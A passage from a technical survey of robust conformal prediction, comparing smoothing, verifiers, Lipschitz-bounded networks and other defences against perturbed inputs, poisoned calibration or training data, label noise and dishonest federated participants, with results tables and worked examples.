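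| ImageNet, RSCP+ | 256 | 1,000 | 100% |
| ImageNet, RSCP+ with transformed score | 256 | 59.1 | Not reported |
| ImageNet, RCP1 | 1 | 34.0 | 96.4% |

Results from different papers are only roughly comparable. Yan and colleagues used 4,750 calibration images for CIFAR-10 and another 500 for the transformation, while the RCP1 experiments used about 205 in total. When Zargarbashi and Bojchevski repeated the RSCP+ test with about 380 labelled images, BinCP still gave smaller sets. Uncorrected RSCP looks good on ImageNet only because its figures leave out the sampling error that a valid certificate must include.

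RCP1 requires the least computation of these methods. On CIFAR-10, its prediction sets were slightly smaller than BinCP's with 150 copies and slightly larger than with 200. On ImageNet, they were about as large as BinCP's with 64 to 128 copies. With a large vision model that first denoises each image, processing 1,000 ImageNet photographs took 33 seconds with one copy per image, as in RCP1, and 71 minutes with 128. For the same amount of computation, an operator can therefore use a more accurate model with RCP1, which makes the sets smaller. An operator who can process thousands of copies per image gets smaller sets and a stronger kind of guarantee from BinCP.

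The one-copy approach extends to conformal risk control, the method for losses other than a missed label. In a test on street scenes, the program marked pixels that might show a car, with a limit of 15% on the average share of car pixels missed. Protecting this limit against attacks of size 0.06 enlarged the marked area from 8.3% to 11.0% of the image, while cars filled 5.4%. The test used one run with 100 calibration images.

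### What a larger radius costs

The sets grow with the radius, and the amount of noise determines how fast. The next table gives BinCP's average set size on CIFAR-10, with APS scores, 2,000 copies and a 90% coverage target. The classifier in each column was trained with that column's amount of noise.

| Radius r | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.53 | 1.89 | 2.48 |
| 0.12 | 1.76 | 2.05 | 2.64 |
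| 0.25 | 2.51 | 2.54 | 2.99 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 3.73 | 3.66 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 10 | 4.58 |

Heavy noise hides details that the classifier needs, so it gives larger sets at small radii. Light noise preserves more detail, but r/σ grows quickly as the radius r increases, and the certificate soon becomes useless. The developer has to choose σ before training, with a particular radius in mind. Ordinary sets without smoothing averaged 1.41 labels in the CAS experiments. With smoothing, the operator has to accept larger sets on average, even though nobody has attacked the great majority of images.

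Robustness enlarges the prediction sets much more with 1,000 classes. RCP1's ImageNet sets averaged 14 labels at r = 0.06, 34 at 0.25, 98 at 0.5 and all 1,000 at r = 1. At r = 0.25, 8% of the sets contained a single label and 43% contained ten or fewer, so some remained useful despite the large average.

RCP1 also needs more calibration data as the radius grows, because the required clean coverage approaches 100%. For a 90% guarantee, a finite threshold requires at least 26 calibration images at r/σ = 0.5, 88 at 1, about 370 at 1.5 and about 1,940 at 2. RCP1 therefore listed all ten CIFAR-10 labels at σ = 0.5 and r = 0.75, where r/σ is 1.5, because the roughly 205 calibration images were too few for a finite threshold. BinCP with 150 copies averaged about 5.9 labels in the same setting.

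The radius is an assumption about the attacker that calibration data can't confirm. With RCP1, the developer can at least calculate the coverage that is still guaranteed if the assumed radius is wrong. A threshold calibrated for r = 0.25 at σ = 0.5 guarantees 93.7% coverage against attacks of size 0.125, 78.3% at size 0.5 and 41% at size 1. Publishing these figures would serve the same purpose as the sensitivity analysis for distribution shift.

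Distance in pixel values is also a poor measure of what people notice. Brightening every pixel of a 224 by 224 photograph by 1% of the range is barely visible, but it moves the photograph by 3.9 units, over 15 times the radius in the comparison above. A certificate at r = 0.25 therefore does not cover a slight change in exposure, let alone a rotated image or a sticker on a road sign.

BinCP and RCP1 can use other types of noise to handle other limits on the attacker. For instance, if the absolute changes in pixel values can sum to at most r, and the noise is uniform over a range of width 2λ, an attack can lower a share by at most r/(2λ). One version of this noise lets the program calculate the shares exactly, which removes the sampling error. Other methods avoid noise by analysing the network's weights or limiting its sensitivity during training.

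## Other defences against perturbed inputs and what they guarantee

Randomized smoothing needs only a model's outputs, but most smoothing methods run the model hundreds of times for each image. A developer who has the network's weights can instead calculate how far an attack could move each score. Other defences don't bound the scores, and they guarantee less than coverage against every attack of a given size.

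### Bounding scores with a verifier

A *neural-network verifier* is a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs for a range of inputs. The simplest kind works layer by layer. If two pixel values can each vary by 0.01 either way, a neuron that adds three times one value to twice the other can vary by 0.05 either way, and the program passes that range to the next layer. The limits are valid but often too wide, because the calculation ignores relations between neurons. If two neurons always carry the same value, between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is zero, but this method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Exact verifiers avoid this excess width but take too long on large networks.

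*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses these limits to account for an attack either at test time or at calibration, the same two options as with smoothing. The calibration version avoids verifying new images, but the developer has to recalibrate to change the radius.

They tested both versions with a 90% coverage target. Each cell gives average set size, then coverage under attack.

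| Benchmark and radius | Ordinary sets | RSCP+ with transformed score | Verifier at test time | Verifier at calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 1.72, 87.8% | 8.36, 98.3% | 4.45, 98.6% | 5.02, 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.02 | 6.70, 89.0% | 26.4, 92.5% | 22.5, 97.1% | 23.7, 98.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 0.02 | 38.2, 88.6% | 90.6, 93.1% | 72.5, 95.8% | 77.8, 96.5% |

The attacks lowered ordinary coverage to only one or two points below the target, while protection with the test-time verifier made the sets 1.9 to 3.4 times as large. Either the limits were loose or much stronger attacks exist. The comparison also puts smoothing at a disadvantage, because the networks hadn't been trained on noisy images. With a noise-trained network and 2,000 copies per image, the smoothing method BinCP averaged 1.53 labels per set on CIFAR-10 at twice the radius.

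Verifiers can handle limits on the attacker that Gaussian smoothing handles poorly, such as a maximum change to each pixel value. With a maximum of 0.001, which is only about a quarter of one brightness level, the test-time version's sets averaged 2.26 labels on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.74 for ordinary sets.

They also work for numerical predictions. With conformalized quantile regression, the robust interval runs from the lowest possible lower quantile minus the threshold to the highest possible upper quantile plus the threshold. For the house with estimated quantiles of $200,000 and $260,000 and a threshold of $8,000, the ordinary interval is $192,000–$268,000. If altering the listing could lower the first estimate to $190,000 or raise the second to $275,000, the robust interval is $182,000–$283,000. In one test on predicting agents' rewards in a simulated game, an attack cut the ordinary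 method's coverage to 74.5%. The test-time version covered 98.5%, with intervals 1.7 times as wide.

Network size is the main obstacle to verification. Verification took about 0.5 seconds per image for the CIFAR-10 network and 7.2 seconds for a larger CIFAR-100 network, compared with 0.09 seconds for 1,024 smoothing copies. A faster verifier took 0.2 seconds on TinyImageNet, but its limits are looser. Jeary and colleagues expect exact verifiers to be too slow for large networks and fast ones to be too imprecise.

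### Networks with limited sensitivity

A network's *Lipschitz constant* is the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 1, moving an image by 0.02 moves the outputs by at most 0.02. For an ordinary network, multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper limit on the network's constant, but it is usually too high to be useful. Ten layers that each have a constant of 2 give a limit of 1,024, even if the network never magnifies a distance that much.

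Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, therefore train networks with constraints that keep the overall constant at 1. Their score is one minus an S-shaped function of a label's raw output, and a temperature T controls how steep the curve is. An attack of size r can then change the score by at most

r/(4T).

With r = 0.02 and T = 0.1, the maximum change is 0.05, so a threshold of 0.72 becomes 0.77. The correction is the same for every image and label, so it doesn't matter whether the developer applies it at calibration or at test time.

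This takes very little computation once the network is trained. On ImageNet, with r = 0.02 and a 90% target, the method took 0.012 seconds per image and averaged 111 labels per set. The smoothing method CAS took 7.92 seconds per image with 1,024 copies and returned all 1,000 labels. But a set of 111 labels is still large. The one-copy smoothing method RCP1 averaged 14 labels at three times the radius, although it used a different network and its guarantee is averaged over the noise.

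The method requires the developer to train a special network, and standard attention layers, which most recent language models and many vision models use, have no fixed Lipschitz constant. It covers only perturbations bounded in Euclidean distance, and Massena and colleagues haven't tested it at the larger radii common in work on smoothing.

The same bounds can show how much coverage ordinary prediction sets would keep under attack. The RSCP and CAS papers gave guarantees for checking this coverage on the calibration images, but Massena and colleagues found that those guarantees were mistaken because the same images had already determined the threshold. Their audit uses fresh images and an exact binomial margin. If the worst-case scores of 85% of 5,000 fresh images stay within the threshold, coverage under attack is at least about 82%, with 99.99% confidence. The bounds hold for every attack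 size at once, so a developer can publish the whole curve of coverage against attack size without choosing a single size.

### Coverage for most perturbations

Sensor noise and compression, not attackers, cause much of the damage to images. For such cases, *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction* (Ghosh, Shi and colleagues, 2023) requires 90% coverage averaged over both images and random perturbations. For each calibration image, the method scores many perturbed copies at the true label and finds the score that, say, 94.7% of them don't exceed. It then sets the threshold so that 95% of images have a value no higher than the threshold. Since 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 0.90, the prediction sets contain the true label for at least 90% of perturbed images.

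The probabilistic method works with any score and needs only one forward pass for a new image. With APS scores, RSCP's prediction sets averaged about 30 labels on CIFAR-100 and 60 on ImageNet, and the probabilistic method's sets had about 20 fewer on average.

A deliberate attack can be far more harmful than random noise of the same size. In an image with 3,072 pixel values, a random perturbation typically has only about 1/55 of its length in the most harmful direction, while an attacker can use the full length. Ghosh and colleagues allow for a change in the noise distribution by increasing the required share of perturbations. If that share is 94.7%, the correction can account for a difference of at most 5.3 points. It can't protect against an attacker who always picks the worst perturbation, because random noise almost never produces that perturbation.

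### Calibrating on attacked examples

If the developer applies the same attack to the calibration images that the attacker will use on new images, the calibration and new images are exchangeable again and the ordinary guarantee holds. This defence needs no bound on the score, but the developer must guess the attack correctly.

*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) examines the effect of wrong guesses about an attack's strength. Its theorem, an approximation for weak attacks, implies that a stronger calibration attack raises coverage. If the attack always finds the worst image within its limit, this is because a larger limit can only raise the calibration scores, and with them the threshold.

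The experiments used a fast attack that calculates the gradient once, then shifts every pixel value up or down by the same amount, choosing the direction that the gradient indicates will increase the model's error. Some networks had also been trained on attacked images, which is called *adversarial training*. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for a vision transformer with a 90% coverage target. Attack strengths are in brightness levels out of 255.

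| Training attack | Coverage: calibration 8, test 2 | Coverage: calibration 8, test 10 | Coverage: calibration 16, test 10 | Set size: calibration 8, test 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 88.2% | 93.1% | 8.0 |
| 4 | 93.6% | 89.4% | 93.7% | 4.4 |
| 8 | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.5% | 2.8 |
| 12 | 70.7% | 91.2% | 88.8% | 1.1 |
| 16 | 67.1% | 92.2% | 87.1% | 1.4 |

For networks with no adversarial training, calibrating at strength 8 kept coverage between 88% and 92% for test attacks of strength 4 to 10. Calibrating at strength 16 kept coverage in the same range for attacks of strength 13 to 18. Qian and Xing suggest using such a tolerance band when the attacker's strength is uncertain.

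But the pattern reversed for networks trained at strength 12 or 16. A stronger calibration attack lowered their coverage, and a test attack much weaker than the calibration attack cut it to about 70%. These networks probably learned to recognize traces of the one-step attack, which reveal the true label. Strongly attacked images would then be easy to classify and would produce a threshold that is too low for nearly clean ones. So the tiny sets in those rows don't show that the networks are robust. Stronger attacks that take many small steps would test this better.

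This defence can also fail against a different kind of attack. In *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, Li (2026) studied language models that classify network traffic. Calibrating on traffic with random changes to the features an attacker controls, such as packet counts, restored coverage against similar random changes. But an attacker who repeatedly queried the model's score for the true label still reduced coverage by up to 19 percentage points.

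Li then removed every feature the attacker could control, along with anything calculated from those features. None of 180 attack attempts changed the remaining features, so the prediction sets stayed the same and coverage was unaffected, but accuracy fell by 7 to 14 percentage points. Removing only the directly controlled features left a coverage gap of 0.5 to 1 point, because features such as average packet size still change with the byte count. This defence doesn't assume any limit on the size of the changes, but it fails if the attacker controls a feature that the developer thought was out of reach. It is hardly possible for photographs, because an attacker can change any pixel.

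### Attacks that enlarge the sets

An attacker can do harm even if the prediction set still contains the right answer. The coverage guarantee doesn't limit set size, so an attack can make a malware detector list every label for every file without violating the guarantee. Analysts then have to inspect every file themselves.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that searches for the perturbation that raises as many wrong labels as possible above the true label in the model's raw outputs. Each wrong label adds nearly 1 to the attacker's objective if its output is far above the true label's, and nearly 0 if it is far below. The attacker needs the model and the true label, but not the threshold or the coverage target.

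They also used the attack for adversarial training. Each training step attacks some of the images, uses the rest to calculate a threshold, and then adjusts the network so that its prediction sets include the true labels of the attacked images and exclude other labels. The next table compares the result with four established adversarial training methods, FGSM, PGD, TRADES and MART, when the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels. The standard attack is PGD, which takes 40 small steps to increase the model's error.

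| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, standard attack | CIFAR-10, set-size attack | CIFAR-100, standard attack | CIFAR-100, set-size attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.00 | 7.07 | 7.29 | 65.0 | 65.6 |
| PGD | 4.15 | 4.47 | 4.50 | 38.2 | 39.2 |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 3.97 | 4.02 | 32.0 | 32.3 |
| MART | 1.29 | 5.19 | 5.40 | 35.1 | 35.4 |
| Set-size attack | 1.24 | 3.24 | 3.11 | 33.7 | 32.1 |

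Coverage stayed between 88% and 91% throughout because the researchers attacked the calibration images as well as the test images, which raised the threshold. If they had set the threshold using clean images, the attack would probably also have removed true labels from the prediction sets, since it moves wrong labels above them in the ranking.

The specialized attack enlarged the prediction sets only slightly more than the standard one did. Training against the specialized attack clearly helped on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it performed about as well as TRADES, and slightly worse under the standard attack. Adversarial training also gives no guarantee against untested attacks.

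A bound on how much an attack can change scores can also limit how large an attacker can make the prediction sets. Suppose an attack can change any score by at most 0.05, and the developer has raised the threshold from 0.72 to 0.77. After an attack, the set can contain only labels that scored at most 0.82 on the clean image. Counting those labels on clean test images therefore gives an upper limit on set size under attack. This limit may be too high to be useful, but the operator can find that out before deployment.

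### A cheap check in place of a full certificate

Sometimes an operator wants one answer and an assurance that no small change to the image has flipped it. Randomized smoothing can certify this for each image, but it takes about 2,000 passes through the network. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces most of that work with a *proxy certificate*. The program adds noise to the image once, runs the network and approves the prediction if the network's confidence exceeds a cut-off.

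Conformal risk control sets the cut-off. The developer runs the full certificate on a few hundred clean, unlabelled images and counts how many the proxy approves but the full certificate rejects. This count can overstate the danger, because a rejected image isn't necessarily vulnerable. The smoothing bound then extends the result to attacked images. To keep false approvals to 5% at r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the rate on clean calibration images must be at most 2.7%, which allows 12 false approvals in 500 images.

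On ImageNet, the proxy certified 56.11% of images with one certification pass each, while the full certificate certified 70.06% with 1,950. Both methods used another 50 passes to choose the label, so the proxy reduced the total from 2,000 passes per image to 51. Running the full certificate only when the proxy rejected an image certified 72.35% of images with an average of 829 passes. This exceeds 70.06% because the proxy certified 2.29% of images that the full certificate rejected.

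The proxy works less well at larger radii. At r = 0.5 it certified 29%, compared with 55% for the full certificate.

With this saving, the guarantee no longer holds for each image. When the full certificate approves an image, the guarantee applies to that image, apart from a small sampling error. The proxy guarantees only that, on average, at most 5% of all inputs are both flipped and approved. If it approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of the approved predictions could be flipped. The rate may be higher in some classes, and an attacker who can choose which images to submit could focus on those the proxy wrongly approves. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the proxy for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets.

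Networks built for certification offer another compromise: they give a guarantee for each image with a single pass, but did worse in Zargarbashi and colleagues' comparison. At about the same radius, the best such network was both correct and certified on 41.2% of ImageNet images, compared with 48.5% for the proxy and 56.1% for full smoothing.

### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Threat covered | Access needed | Cost for a new input | Guarantee |
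|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, many copies | Any change up to a set distance | Outputs, ideally from a noise-trained model | Hundreds or thousands of passes | Coverage against the worst change |
| Smoothing, one copy | Any change up to a set distance, chosen before the noise | Outputs, ideally from a noise-trained model | 1 pass | Coverage averaged over the noise |
| Verifier | Any change up to a set size, by several measures | Weights of a small or medium network | 0.2 to 7 seconds, or 1 pass if used at calibration | Coverage against the worst change |
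| Lipschitz-bounded network | Any change up to a set straight-line distance | A specially trained network | 1 pass | Coverage against the worst change |
| Calibration on random noise | Noise from a known distribution | Outputs | 1 pass | Coverage averaged over the noise |
| Calibration on attacked examples | The attack used in calibration | Whatever that attack requires | 1 pass | Coverage against that attack only |
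| Unreachable features | Any change to the features the attacker controls | A model trained on the other features | 1 pass | Same coverage as without an attack |
| Adversarial training alone | Attacks similar to those in training | Control over training | 1 pass | None under attack |
| Proxy certificate | Any change up to a set distance, chosen before the noise | Outputs | 51 passes | An average limit on approved, flipped predictions |

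An operator who can only query someone else's model is limited to methods that need only its outputs. If that model handles noise badly, a separate denoising model can clean each noisy copy of the input first. A developer who controls training has more options and can combine them. Adversarial training, for instance, tends to tighten the bounds a verifier computes, so smaller prediction sets give the same guarantee. The operator should decide whether the threat is random noise or an attacker before comparing methods by set size, because calibrating on random noise gives small sets but doesn't protect against someone who chooses the perturbation.

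## Protecting the calibration data from tampering

The defences against altered inputs assume that the calibration data is clean. An attacker who alters that data can move the threshold and so change the prediction sets for every later input, whereas altering one new image affects only one prediction.

### What a few altered scores can do

With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the 901st-lowest score. If an attacker replaces the 20 highest scores with very low ones, the threshold drops to the score that used to rank 881st, and average coverage falls to 881/1,001, or 88.0%. The table compares this with other changes to 20 examples.

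| Change to the calibration data | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0% |
| Replace the 20 highest scores with very low ones | 88.0% |
| Delete the 20 highest scores | 88.2% |
| Add 20 very low scores | 89.8% |
| Replace 20 randomly chosen scores with very low ones | 89.8% |
| Replace the 20 lowest scores with very high ones | 92.0% |

Most of the damage comes from removing high scores, because only a tenth of the examples lie above the threshold and about 18 of 20 randomly chosen examples were already below it. A colleague who tries to clean the data by deleting the 20 examples that the model fits worst does almost as much harm as the attacker if those examples were correctly labelled.

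Testing may not reveal the loss of coverage. On 1,000 clean test examples, the tampered threshold misses about 120 true labels instead of 100, but roughly 7% of untampered thresholds would miss at least that many by chance.

The developer can correct for this by using the 921st score. Replacing one score shifts each of the others by at most one place in the sorted list, so the 921st observed score is at least as high as the 901st clean one, whichever 20 the attacker changed. If nobody has tampered with the data, coverage is 92.0% and the sets are slightly larger than necessary. In general, the developer raises the rank by one for each bad example they want to tolerate. With 1,000 examples, this works for up to 99 bad ones, and at 100 the threshold becomes infinite.

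An attacker may prefer to make the prediction sets useless by putting every label in every set. This takes 100 very high calibration scores with the ordinary threshold, but only 80 with the higher threshold at rank 921.

### Altered labels and altered inputs

An attacker usually can't change scores directly, but changing a label can have the same effect. The attacker looks for images the model misclassifies and replaces the true label with the model's prediction. The new label has a low score, and a search for labels that differ from the model's predictions won't find it.

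The paper that introduced the smoothing method CAS also gives certificates for calibration data. The certificate for labels uses the highest threshold that could come from any dataset differing from the observed one in at most a set number of labels. The clean dataset is one of these, so the threshold is at least as high as the one the clean data would give. The result is usually the same as adding ranks, because almost every image has some wrong label with a very high score.

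On CIFAR-10, Zargarbashi and colleagues found that changing one calibration label lowered coverage from 89.7% to 87.2%, and changing two lowered it to 85.9%. The certified thresholds restored it to about 90%. On clean data, protecting against two changed labels increased the average prediction set from 1.41 to 1.62 labels. They describe calibration sets of 100 to 150 images. At that size, by the rank argument, each changed label can lower coverage by at most one percentage point, so some other detail of the test must explain part of the 2.5-point drop from the first label.

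If the attacker can only alter the images slightly, randomized smoothing bounds how far each score can have moved. Protecting against changes of size 0.12 to three calibration images gave sets of 1.84 labels on average, and protecting against such changes to all of them gave 3.17. At size 0.25, protecting all the images gave 7.32 labels out of ten. A developer can combine the certified threshold with the smoothing bound for new images to protect against attacks on both the calibration data and the new images, but each protection enlarges the sets.

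### Tampering with the training data

Poisoned training data don't by themselves break the average coverage guarantee, which doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. However, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) point out in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* that an attacker who knows the calibration examples can make the model perform unusually well on those examples, which makes the threshold too low for other data. Drawing the calibration examples after training prevents this.

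An attacker can also change the prediction sets for chosen inputs while average coverage stays at the target level. Li, Chen and colleagues designed such attacks in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Conformal Prediction* (2024) and found that existing defences against ordinary poisoning were ineffective.

Scholten and Günnemann limit the influence of each example by splitting the data. They divide the training set into 100 parts, train a classifier on each, and base a label's score on how many classifiers vote for it. They assign each image to a part according to its own pixel values, so adding or deleting one image affects only one classifier. They also divide the calibration set, for example into 22 parts, and compute a threshold and a prediction set from each. With a 90% target, the final set includes a label if at least 18 of the 22 sets contain it.

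Changing four calibration examples can affect at most four of these sets. A label in all 22 sets therefore stays in the final set, but a label in only 21 might drop out. If the attacker can change five examples, the method can't certify any label. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 calibration images and 50,000 training images.

| Examples the attacker may change | Coverage on clean data | Average set size | Sets certified not to lose a label |
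|---|---|---|---|
| 4 calibration | 90.2% | 0.94 | Over 93% |
| 4 training | 90.7% | 3.18 | Over 34% |
| 3 training and 3 calibration | 92% | 3.41 | Over 31% |

The certificates against added labels are stronger. With 15 altered calibration examples, over 87% of the sets still can't gain a label. But the 93% figure partly reflects empty sets, which count automatically because they have no label to lose. An average size of 0.94 means that at least 6% of the sets were empty.

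It isn't clear that splitting the calibration data helps. Four replacements move a single threshold by at most four ranks, and the true label of a new image has only a 4 in 1,001 chance of scoring in that gap. The proof of average coverage also assumes that the 22 sets err independently, although they all use the same model on the same image. To be included, a label must score no higher than the fifth-lowest of the 22 thresholds. With ordinary thresholds from 45 images each, this rule gives average coverage of about 88%. The measured coverage of 90.2% shows no such shortfall, but developers who use the method should check coverage on fresh data.

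Splitting the training data addresses a problem that a higher threshold can't, but each classifier then learns from about 500 images instead of 50,000. This makes the classifiers much less accurate and the prediction sets more than three times as large. The certificate covers about a third of these sets against changes to four of the 50,000 training images.

### Honest mistakes in the labels

Most wrong labels come from annotators rather than attackers, and they usually raise coverage. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) used 10,000 images, each labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated on one person's label for each image, and about 5% of these labels differed from the majority vote. The prediction sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time, above the 90% target.

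This happens because wrong labels tend to have high scores, which push the threshold up. If 5% of labels are wrong and all of them score above the threshold, the 90% of examples at or below it all have correct labels, so the threshold covers 0.90/0.95 = 94.7% of correct labels. The actual increase was smaller, presumably because some wrong labels were plausible enough to score low.

Wrong labels can lower coverage instead of raising it when the model makes the same mistakes as the annotators. In a simulation with ten classes and 5% wrong labels in both the training and calibration data, random errors raised coverage to about 94%, but labelling the rarest classes as the most common one lowered it below the target. Einbinder and colleagues mention that this can happen in medicine, where annotators may mark rare abnormal cases as normal. They still consider a correction unnecessary except in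 extreme cases, which seems too relaxed for a tool meant to find rare diseases.

*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2023) derives how wrong labels change each class's coverage when every class has its own threshold. Coverage differs from the target by the difference between the share of cases truly in the class that score within its threshold and the share of cases labelled as that class that do. Suppose doctors label 80% of melanomas correctly but miss the hardest 20%. A threshold that covers 90% of the labelled melanomas might cover only half of the missed ones, and true coverage would be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%.

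Errors in numerical data follow the same pattern. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each calibration example has a probability ε of coming from another distribution. Coverage on clean cases can then fall below the target by at most ε times the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the clean and contaminated scores. Large outliers widen the intervals and keep coverage at or above the target, but contaminated examples with unusually small errors can lower coverage. If a fifth of the calibration readings were copies of the model's own predictions, their errors would be zero, and coverage would fall from a 90% target to (0.9 − 0.2)/0.8 = 87.5%.

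### Correcting for a known error rate

When random errors make the sets too large, a developer who knows the error rate can shrink them again. Suppose an annotator picks one of K labels at random with probability ε and is otherwise right. A random label falls in the prediction set with a probability equal to the set's size divided by K, so

coverage of the noisy labels = (1 − ε) · true coverage + ε · (average set size)/K.

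In one of Clarkson and colleagues' simulations, with five classes and ε = 0.2, ordinary sets averaged 2.71 labels. For sets that cover 90% of the noisy labels, the formula gives 99.0% coverage of the true labels, and the measured coverage was 98.9%. The researchers' correction estimates this excess coverage at each threshold and chooses a lower threshold, with a margin for estimation error. In that simulation, it reduced the average set to 1.49 labels and coverage to 91.5%. Across all eight combinations of dataset and model, it reduced coverage from between 95% and 99% to about 92%.

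The margin for estimation error grows with the number of classes, and *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) found that with many classes it made the prediction sets too large to be useful. Sets built without the margin reached the required coverage in experiments, but they lack the finite-sample guarantee.

These corrections also assume that, among cases with the same true label, the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on the input. The errors of the doctors who miss the hardest melanomas violate this assumption, and a correction that lowers the threshold would make their patients' coverage worse. Overestimating the error rate is also risky. For regression, *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) found that assuming too little noise left the intervals too wide and assuming too much made them too narrow, although both effects were minor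 in its tests.

### Calibration data from several parties

*Federated* conformal prediction lets hospitals that can't share patient records calibrate a model together. Each hospital computes scores on its own patients and sends a summary to a central server, which estimates a common threshold. A dishonest or careless hospital can send an incorrect summary.

A hospital that reports false scores can't choose which of the other hospitals' scores to remove, so it can lower coverage only by a limited amount. If dishonest hospitals hold 40% of the data and report only very low scores, the threshold still covers (0.9 − 0.4)/0.6 = 83% of honest cases. Calibrating at 94% instead of 90% would restore the target without identifying the dishonest hospitals. But if they report only very high scores, any share above 10% makes every prediction set contain every label. To prevent that, the server has to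 find and exclude the false reports.

*Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does this by comparing histograms of scores. In computer science, "Byzantine" describes participants who may behave arbitrarily. The server measures how far each hospital's histogram lies from its nearest neighbours, then calibrates on the hospitals with the smallest distances, keeping as many as are presumed honest. The next table gives coverage and average set size with 40% dishonest participants and a 90% target.

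| Data | False low scores, no defence | False low scores, filtered | False high scores, no defence | False high scores, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.9%, 1.76 | 89.7%, 2.32 | 100%, 10 | 89.2%, 2.35 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 82.5%, 27.8 | 90.3%, 43.5 | 100%, 200 | 90.4%, 43.7 |
| Sleep stages | 83.5%, 1.10 | 90.1%, 1.37 | 100%, 6 | 90.1%, 1.37 |
| Tissue images | 83.7%, 1.06 | 90.0%, 1.36 | 100%, 9 | 90.0%, 1.34 |

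These attacks are easy to spot because the false histograms look nothing like the honest ones. An attacker who imitates an honest hospital more closely may get past the filter, but then has less effect on the threshold. The guarantee requires that honest participants outnumber dishonest ones and that the server already knows how much data each holds. The guarantee weakens as the honest hospitals' scores differ more from one another.

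The server also needs an estimate of how many participants are dishonest. If the estimate is too low, false reports remain. If it is too high, the server excludes honest hospitals, starting with those whose patients are most unusual, and the threshold no longer reflects those patients. Kang and colleagues estimate the number by finding the split at which a single normal distribution fits the kept histograms well and the rest badly. This works best when the false histograms are far from the honest ones.

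### Choosing how many bad examples to allow

Nobody can tell from a calibration score whether someone has altered it, so the number of altered examples to allow for has to come from knowledge of how the data were collected. A natural limit is the largest number of examples that one person or supplier could have changed. If no annotator labelled more than 40 of the 1,000 photographs, allowing for 40 bad labels protects against any one annotator, and the threshold moves to the 941st score.

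Published label error rates are a weaker guide to the possible extent of tampering. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, a talk based on the paper by Einbinder and colleagues, Romano (2023) cites an analysis of ten widely used datasets in which 3.4% of labels were wrong on average, and 6% in ImageNet. These are mostly honest mistakes, which tend to raise the threshold anyway, and their frequency doesn't measure how many labels an attacker could change.

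The developer can also have a trusted expert recheck a random sample. If the expert rechecks 200 of the 1,000 examples and finds nothing wrong, then with 95% confidence at most 13 of the 1,000 are bad, and the 914th score is high enough. A recheck can't reveal deleted examples, so the developer also needs a record of what was collected.

If an attacker changes more examples than the threshold allows for, coverage declines gradually. With 1,000 calibration examples, each extra changed example lowers average coverage by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a threshold that allows for 20 still gives at least 87% if the attacker changes 50. With 100 examples, each extra one can lower coverage by up to a full point. A larger calibration set therefore gives more protection against an attacker who can change a fixed number of examples, but not against one who controls a fixed share of them.

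## Combining group fairness with robustness to shift and attack

A hospital might want its prediction sets to contain the right diagnosis for 90% of patients in each ethnic group, even if someone alters the scans or a new clinic sends different patients. Methods exist for group fairness and for robustness, but meeting each requirement separately doesn't guarantee coverage within each group under shift or attack. Dividing the calibration data by group also produces smaller calibration sets, which are easier to tamper with.

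### Why separate guarantees do not add up

A guarantee of 90% coverage under attack applies to the average over all inputs. If a group makes up a tenth of patients, average coverage can be 90% even when an attack removes the right diagnosis from all of that group's sets. Zargarbashi and colleagues, who developed the smoothing method CAS, list uneven group coverage as a limitation and leave combining robustness with fairness to future work. In their later paper on proxy certificates, they state that the limit on false approvals doesn't apply to any particular class or subpopulation.

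Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that attacking a chosen 10% of the questions put to language models cut coverage on those questions by about 40 percentage points, while overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%.

Per-group thresholds are instead vulnerable to changes within a group. They work well when the mix of groups changes, because a group's coverage depends only on its own threshold and scores. Octadion and colleagues confirmed this on Waterbirds and CelebA. When they reduced the share of images whose label matched the background or annotated sex from 95% to 50%, worst-group coverage varied by at most 2.4 points. They didn't test changes within a group. If a new scanner raises the scores of one group's patients, for example, that group's old threshold is too low and its coverage falls.

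*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two hospitals and two equally common groups of patients, A and B. Per-group thresholds give each group exactly 90% coverage overall, but the first hospital has 80% coverage for group A and 100% for group B, and the second has the reverse. If the first hospital's share of patients rises from 50% to 80%, coverage for group A falls to 84%, although nothing has changed within either hospital.

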